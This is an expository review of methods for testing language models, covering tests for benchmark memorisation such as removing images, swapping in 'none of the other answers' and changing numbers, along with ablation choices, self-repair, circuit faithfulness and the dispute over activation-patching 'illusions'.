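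They infer that the model works in two modes, and that when it behaves as if it had an image, it picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. If so, tests with a notice underestimate how much those patterns help a model answer the benchmark. The fall in accuracy supports that warning, at least for GPT-5.1. The explanation is much less secure, because the notice combined a report of the missing image, an invitation to guess and a request for a written reason, any of which could change the score. A sham control would add the same words with the image still attached. If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be causing some of the drop. Testing the report and the invitation to guess separately would narrow down the cause further.

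Silently removing the images isn't neutral either, because the instructions still told the model to answer from an image. A separate test measured how often models described absent images with no sign of doubt. They did so over 60% of the time on average with plain questions, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt added a similar instruction to rely on the visual evidence. The benchmark prompts also named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that this alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two benchmarks, so the instructions gave the model a cue separate from the questions.

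*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses blank images and also substitutes real images of the right kind from other questions. A mismatched X-ray looks like a normal input, much as a natural filling does for a classifier, but it can push the model towards a wrong answer. After the model was trained to decline such questions, it no longer invented answers for blank images, and its remaining failures were on the mismatched ones.

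### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

A model that has memorised an answer should do worse when that answer is removed from the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct for 68 of them. All six models did worse on those 68 than on the original versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

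The altered questions can be harder even for a model that truly reasons, although Bedi and colleagues argue that such a model should keep its score because the medicine is unchanged. The original question only requires the model to see that one option is better than the rest, while the altered version requires it to rule out every remaining option. Suppose a candidate who has memorised nothing correctly rejects any given wrong option 90% of the time. If three wrong options remain and the errors are independent, the candidate rejects all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The problem is worse when medical questions ask for the best treatment, because the second-best may be defensible once the best has been removed. The 32 discarded questions suggest that the swap often produces a flawed question, and the study relied on one clinician to catch these.

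Adding an option such as "Something else" can also raise scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that reasoned wrongly, failed to find their result among the options and chose "Something else", which was the correct answer. This accounted for around 11% of GPT-4o's faulty multiple-choice responses. Dropping the options altogether can make questions unclear. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, and some no longer made clear how much detail the answer needed.

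Two controls would separate these effects from memory. The first is a sham that puts "None of the other answers" in place of a wrong option and leaves the right one. A fall in the score there would show that the phrase itself causes trouble. It would not test the extra difficulty of rejecting every option, so the second control makes the real swap in questions written after the model's training:

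effect of memory ≈ drop on public questions − drop on unseen questions

If the swap lowered a model's score by 16 points on MedQA and by 14 on new questions of similar difficulty, memory would explain about 2 of the 16 points. Testing people on the original and altered questions would show how much harder the swap makes them for people, though models may not find the same things hard.

Bedi and colleagues report neither control. Their results show only that several models of early 2025 became much less accurate when they had to reject every listed answer. That drop might matter in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be on anyone's list, but it doesn't measure memorisation. Current models may not show the same drop, since the two models built for extended reasoning lost the least accuracy. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four later reasoning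 models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 unaltered questions from Japan's medical licensing exams. Those scores show that accuracy on ordinary questions has improved, but not how accurate the models would be after the swap.

### Changing the names and numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems that were probably in many models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of its scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that the models were replicating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

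A drop in accuracy on altered questions is evidence of memorisation only if the variants are no harder than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they had kept the numbers in similar ranges. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* checked the one template printed in full. The original problem had 62 toys, but the variants had between 100 and 500, so the template could not produce the original. The post then measured how often two models made mistakes in addition. It estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the original and 82.1% with the new ones. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template, and the same calculation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a gap of only 0.8 points.

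Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, compared the numbers across the whole dataset and confirmed that they were larger in the variants. They also reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only 8 showed a statistically significant drop. They then added the size of the numbers to the analysis, measured as

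γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the problem

A problem containing 62 and 8 has a γ of about 2.7, and one containing 300 and 50 has about 4.2. With γ included, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 models.

A drop that isn't significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original problems. For Gemma-2B, one of those four, the odds of a right answer were still about half as high on a variant as on an original. More direct evidence comes from asking the models to write a short program and letting a computer do the arithmetic. With the usual prompt, Phi-2 scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants. With programs, it scored 63.0% and 66.6%, so it could evidently set up the new problems but had been getting the arithmetic wrong.

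Changing the prompt can itself lower accuracy. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21%, and it often gave no answer. Two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, did worse on the altered questions, and the size of the numbers didn't explain the drop. But the drop was no longer significant with any of the four alternative prompts. For those two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training, though they concede that the models might simply be sensitive to format.

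So the evidence supports only a narrower claim than the original, that a few small and now old models plausibly memorised patterns. A better test would draw the new numbers from ranges that match the originals. It would also make the same changes to newly written problems. A model has no memorised answers to those, so an equally large drop in accuracy on them must have another cause.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a larger drop when they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and even GPT-4o went from 94.9% to 63.0%. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original altered problems were not public, so a model wrote new clauses for 945 problems. These again produced large drops, but many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as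 a remark that officials had later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. When another model, GPT-5.5, kept only the 117 problems whose added clause was irrelevant, the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

That is a strong reason to doubt that these models fail at such problems because they match patterns. However, GPT-5.5 may find a clause ambiguous for the same reasons that the tested models are misled by it, and the filter would then remove the problems that would expose a fault. A second model judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero under this looser filter. Asking people to solve the same 945 problems would be a more independent check, since a clause that also changes their answers is a flaw in the question.

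## Does switching off an internal component show what it does?

Ablation overwrites the output of a component inside a model. It leaves the model's input unchanged, unlike hiding part of a photograph or rewording a question. A component can't simply be switched off, so a researcher has to choose which numbers replace its output, just as someone hiding pixels has to choose what to fill them with.

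A common test case is completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the ball to", where the right answer is "Tom". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and have studied in great detail how GPT-2 small performs it.

### What "off" can mean

Write A(x) for a component's normal output on an input x. An ablation replaces it with another value, a. The common choices are:

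- zero ablation: a is zero
- mean ablation: a is the component's average output over many inputs
- resample ablation: a is the component's output on another input, picked at random
- counterfactual ablation: a is its output on a near copy of x that lacks the crucial information, such as the same sentence with different names
- noise: a is A(x) plus random numbers, though some researchers add the noise where the prompt enters the model
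- optimal ablation: a is the constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, define its constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on a random input X from the task, M(X, a) is the model's prediction with the component's output fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over inputs. No formula gives a* directly, so a computer starts from the component's average output and adjusts it in small steps until the damage stops shrinking.

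The argument for this constant is that it minimizes spoofing (the harm done by the replacement value itself), so the damage better reflects deletion (the loss of what the component conveyed about the input). Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same amount, because none of their replacement values depends on the current input, so they differ only in spoofing. By definition, no other fixed value does less damage than a*. Resampling can't do less either, because it uses a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them.

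For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was about a ninth of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. So even with mean ablation, the mildest of those three, about two-thirds of a typical component's measured importance was spoofing. Zero ablation also changed which components looked important. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible reference because it uses a near copy of the input, which introduces few contradictions, but it can leave useful information in place.

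Noise can also make it harder to tell which layers matter. To find where a model stores facts, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), restore the normal output of a few layers, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. When Li and Janson did this in GPT-2 XL with noise, the best group of five neighbouring attention layers restored 20.2%, and groups in the middle of the model restored 7.0% on average. When they corrupted the subject with an optimal constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. They had fitted the constant to make recovery as good as possible, which may have raised the first figure but doesn't readily explain why the second fell.

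Fitting is also the main weakness of optimal ablation. The constant contains no information about any particular input, but it can contain information about the task, such as a general push towards first names. This hardly matters with one component, but when researchers ablate most of a model and fit a constant for each part, they are doing something close to light retraining. Li and Janson found that a set of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour on IOI with 62% less loss when they replaced the rest with optimal constants instead of means. They take this as evidence that small parts of the model explain more of its behaviour than anyone had known, but some of the improvement may come from information about the task in the fitted constants.

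### How the replacement changes the verdict

In GPT-2 small, replacing a component's output with its mean usually does less damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found the opposite in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They ablated growing numbers of feature maps, each the output of one filter across the whole image. Setting the maps to zero hurt accuracy significantly less than setting them to their mean, so they used zero in all their other experiments. This is probably because these networks turn every negative value into zero, which makes zero a common output that roughly means the filter found nothing. The mean is a faint signal across the whole image, which real images may seldom produce. An attention head's output has no such natural zero. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing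 and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that "ablation is not removal", because it systematically shifts activations off-distribution.

The choice of replacement also determines what counts as part of the task. Suppose a head sends the same signal on every IOI sentence, indicating that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation preserves that signal, so the head appears useless. Zero ablation deletes it, and the model may stop producing names at all. Both results are correct, but mean ablation tests only the part of the head's output that varies between sentences, while zero ablation tests the whole output.

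Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the result can depend on how a component is switched off. They used tiny transformers compiled from written programs, whose workings are therefore known. One program reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection inside the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value from another text, so the information is preserved and the model still works. Zero ablation removes the information, and the model fails. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation result as the correct answer when grading three algorithms that use resampling to find important connections, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted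 two of the algorithms to work on connections and graded all three against the resampling result. All three then scored perfectly.

These algorithms search for circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task, and the usual test is to ablate everything else and check whether the model can still do it. For IOI, the faithfulness score is

faithfulness = 100% × (lead of the right name, with the rest ablated) / (lead of the right name, in the intact model)

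The lead is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities.

The researchers who discovered the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit while varying the method. They ablated whole components or single connections, replaced activations with means or resampled values, and either did or didn't treat each position in the sentence separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead. The version closest to the original description of the circuit had a median well above 100%.

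The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one sentence and 1 on another in the intact model, and by 2 on both when only the circuit is running. Dividing the average leads gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflected scores that were too high offsetting scores that were too low.

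The problem persists in newer work. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, found by swapping in activations from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.00 in both Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined whether circuits extracted from one range of inputs work better on that range. They did under resampling, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model. The advantage wasn't significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation, reversing in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the substituted activations, so a test using only resampling would have suggested that the circuits were specialised.

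### When the rest of the model makes up the loss

Spoofing makes components look more important than they are, while compensation makes them look less important, in some models by a large amount. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion weights. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the word that the model favours. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect later layers. The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

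For most layers, ablation lowered the favoured word's logit by less than the layer directly added to it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally lower that logit also lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, so a layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.3. The pattern was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

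An earlier explanation was that models learn such robustness from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But this model's developers trained it without dropout, so its robustness must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

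self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, and the model predicted the right word better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct a single result by a standard amount, such as adding back 70%.

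Part of this repair has nothing to do with other components taking over. A transformer adds up the outputs of its components and then divides the sum by its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With S for the divisor before ablation and S′ for the divisor afterwards, a head in the last layer has the effect

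change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word's logit is 10 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head that added 0.5 changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Removing one that added only 0.1 raises it by 0.2 − 0.102, or about 0.1, even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases under zero ablation, and they estimate that rescaling could account for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Some of what looks like repair is therefore another side effect of the ablation. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the replacement value. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the words where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resampling and in all cases under zero ablation.

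The remaining compensation could work in two ways. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 2. A backup that was idle may now supply the other 3. Or some neuron may always cancel 60% of whatever the head contributes, so the intact model gets 5 − 3 = 2 from the pair, and ablating the head removes both the 5 and the −3. In that case nothing switched on, and 2 is the head's true net contribution. A single ablation can't distinguish the two because the logit falls by 2 either way.

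*Every Ablation Is a Dose* distinguishes them by varying the strength of the intervention. Its authors had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then turned the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through the midpoint between a true statement and its false partner (λ = 0) to the partner's value (λ = −1). A backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then respond. A standing counterweight should respond in proportion:

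contribution to the verdict = own contribution + γλ

Here γ is a fixed number for each downstream neuron or combination of neurons, and a negative γ means that the neuron or combination opposes the core. Of the 81 neurons or combinations that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the core. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

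That is good evidence for counterweights on this task. The paper's broader claim, that self-repair generally consists of counterweights, is less secure. The tests covered only neurons and combinations whose output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, and the linear relationship held only up to full reversal of the signal. On IOI in GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads within reach fitted the same law.

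On either account, a small drop in performance doesn't prove that a component does nothing. This affects a well-known conclusion from Morcos and colleagues, who found that ablating feature maps that respond mainly to one class of image did no more damage than ablating others, and suggested that networks may not need such selective units. McGrath and colleagues caution that such studies also need to examine how the rest of the network responds, since more important components may be more robust to ablation.

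One way to examine the response is to ablate a component a second time while blocking the suspected compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a head u repairs the loss of a set of heads S as

repair by u = performance with S ablated − performance with S ablated and u held at its normal output

If performance drops further when u is held at its normal output and can't respond, u had been compensating. But holding u fixed is another intervention. Its normal output may now contradict the altered activations around it, so some of the extra drop could be due to spoofing.

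### A circuit whose removal breaks everything

A large drop is also hard to interpret, because the component may be necessary for almost anything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

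For each task, they took 1,000 examples and estimated how much each component mattered to the answer. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately, and it contains thousands of neurons. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to approximate what would happen if a component's output came from a similar prompt with a different answer. The top 10% of components for each example formed that example's circuit, and the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. They then set the whole task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components.

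The component circuits passed the usual checks. They were consistent, since in the median case 88.6% of an example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating them also did much more damage than ablating a random set, and the difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy. But Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit and tested the other five tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated

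Removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. The neuron circuits were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit, so the task's circuit is a poor description of how the model handles any one example.

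Zero ablation could have caused the lack of specificity by disrupting everything downstream, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using averages over altered prompts from the task. They also scored components with a second method, RelP. Below, "extra damage" means how much more accuracy was lost than with a random set of components, as a share of the original accuracy.

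| Circuits | Extra damage, zero ablation | Extra damage, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 56% | 59% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 11% | 14% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 50% | 45% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

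The contrast between component and neuron circuits held under both ablation methods. The scoring method made a bigger difference. Under zero ablation, the extra damage was five times as large for component circuits found with EAP-IG as for those found with RelP. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The makeup of a component circuit could therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

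The make-up of the component circuits complicates the comparison with random sets. Li and Subramani drew each random set from outside the circuit and aimed to match its number of heads and MLP blocks. But Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consisted of about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks. That leaves about two outside the circuit, too few for a matching random set. The components used instead were probably less important to the model, which would inflate the 56%. Unsurprisingly, a model without nearly all of its MLP blocks also fails at science questions, not just addition. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because they averaged only 2,242 of the same model's 239,616 neurons.

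This objection applies less to a further experiment. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every example, which made the EAP-IG circuits roughly a third as large. For pairs of tasks, they then separately ablated the components the two circuits shared and those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit mostly hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

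In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that such components may be general machinery, and that reusing it may help models handle new problems. If so, addition does need these components, as the ablation indicated, but calling them the addition circuit would be a mistake. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds for larger models or for tasks with long answers.

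### Controls for an ablation

The usual sham ablates a random set of components of equal size. *Circuit Condensation* reports that for IOI, median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the circuit's connections and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random ones. Only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut individually, so testing them one at a time would have missed most of the effect. But many connections in a network do very little, so cutting a random set of them is a weak sham. The random components should match the chosen ones in type and depth, and preferably in how strongly they normally influence later layers. Where the circuit takes up most of the available components, as in Gemma 2 2B, the remedy is to test a smaller circuit.

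Ablating random components for comparison can show that a circuit matters more than an arbitrary part of the model, but not that it matters for one task in particular. Testing that requires measuring performance on unrelated tasks after the same ablation, and the model has to start well above chance on them. The five models scored between 57% and 88% on true-or-false logic, where guessing gives about 50%, so some of them had little accuracy to lose on that task. Closely related tasks are also poor controls because they may need the same abilities, which would explain why the easy and hard science questions, taken from the same benchmark, had overlapping neuron circuits.

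Repeating the ablation with several replacement values helps to detect spoofing. Li and Subramani found that zero and mean ablation agreed, which makes it less likely that one unusual value caused the result, although both values may be unnatural. The two methods can also disagree for a legitimate reason, because zero ablation deletes signals that stay the same across inputs and mean ablation keeps them. Miller and colleagues therefore advise choosing the method to suit the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

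## Can an edit to a model's activations produce the behaviour it seems to reveal?

Unlike ablation, activation patching replaces a component's output with an informative value, taken from a run on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves a component's output on the Eiffel Tower sentence, then substitutes it for the same component's output while the model runs on the Colosseum sentence. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to hold the landmark's location.

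Researchers often want to be more precise than a whole component. The activations at one point in a model are a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions, and a feature may correspond to one direction in that space. Patching along a direction v (of length 1) changes only how far the state lies along v:

edited state = h + (v·s − v·h) v

Here h is the state on the current input, s is the state on the other input, and v·h is the amount of h that lies along v. Steering uses no second input. It adds αv to h, where α is a strength the researcher chooses.

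Patching and steering both put the model in a state that it didn't compute itself. If the output then changes as predicted, the edited direction may carry the feature in normal operation, or the unnatural state may have changed the output through some other mechanism. Such side effects usually show up as damage in ablation, but in patching and steering they can look like a successful experiment.

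### States that the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can create an unnatural state out of two natural ones. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. One state lies on the right-hand edge, at a horizontal distance r from the centre, and another lies at the top, at a vertical distance r. A researcher takes the horizontal coordinate from the state on the right and the vertical coordinate from the state at the top. The edited state is r to the right of the centre and r above it, so its distance from the centre is

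√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

which is outside the disc. The proof extends to more dimensions and other shapes. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates is safe from this. Many patches within a disc still land inside it, so the proof shows that a large enough experiment will produce divergent states, but not how many or how far out.

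Grant and colleagues examined three common methods of editing states in language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. The second passes the state through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a state down into a few features and rebuilds it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains one or more directions so that patching along them changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. They compared edited and natural states by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger between edited and natural states than between two sets of natural states.

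The methods can still be valid, because an unnatural state doesn't always affect later layers. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, then adding any n for which Wn = 0 has no effect, since W(h + n) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers depend only on the sign of some number, an unusual size makes no difference as long as the sign is the usual one.

Divergence matters more when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

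- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if the outputs of its three units add up to more than zero. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and unit 3 outputs zero on all four. A researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0). In the edited state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), units 1 and 2 still output zero but unit 3 outputs 0.5. The answer changes to "A", but only through unit 3, which has no role in recognising natural A states. The same edit to the other B state also changes the answer to "A", but through unit 1, which is a normal route, so the researcher can't tell from the answers alone that the two edits worked differently.

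An edit can also seem harmless in every context tested and still cause problems in another. In an extended version of this network, a third answer, "C", normally requires a context value above 1. After the edit, any value above 0.75 is enough, so a researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by changing how DAS is trained. For each edit, they work out which feature values the edited state should have, average some natural states that have those values, and penalise the distance from that average:

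total loss = error in behaviour + ε × distance from the natural average

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. Training on an artificial task used a form of the penalty alone, applied only to the directions that DAS had found. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time. Across 30 training runs, those with lower divergence also tended to have higher accuracy on classes left out of training.

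However, a state close to the average of natural states may not be natural itself. In the network above, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero in that state, so the network doesn't answer "A". Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

### The dispute over dormant directions

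Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had argued that DAS can find a direction that works for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three units:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 1, the disconnected unit, varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2, the dormant unit, could affect the output but is always zero. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Suppose the current input is 1, the other input is 5, and a researcher patches along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would also have given 5, but this edit left unit 3 unchanged. The disconnected unit determined the size of the edit, which changed the output through the dormant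 unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to pick the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to find the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between these two groups, and earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside this block and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They measured the percentage of the correct name's lead that patching each direction removed. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average.

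| What the researchers patched | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

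The direction in the MLP block removed almost half of the lead, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output. Patching everything the block computed slightly helped the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the block has learned.

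Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They first applied the test to unit 3 of the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. This direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a sound direction seems to fail the test.

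This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues defined the test as patching along the line through that part, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because in a network with a single output, every direction has the same connected part apart from its length. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the sound one only 20%. So neither version of the test identifies the illusory direction in the example meant to illustrate it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs and the connected parts can differ in more than length.

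Wu and colleagues also regard an edit that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They object that an edit can remove a large share of the right name's lead without changing anything of interest. For example, if that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of its lead is gone. This criticism of the measure is fair, but GPT-2's lead was much larger. The odds were typically about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of that lead reduces them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to the signal, so a single component can matter without flipping the answer.

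The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues switched facts in GPT-2 XL, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model give the other answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The IOI experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, places and wording.

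The remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues hold that an effective direction is a fact about the network, whatever its geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could describe the MLP block as containing two signals that normally cancel, with the patch altering only one of them. They find this implausible because their results suggest that almost every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

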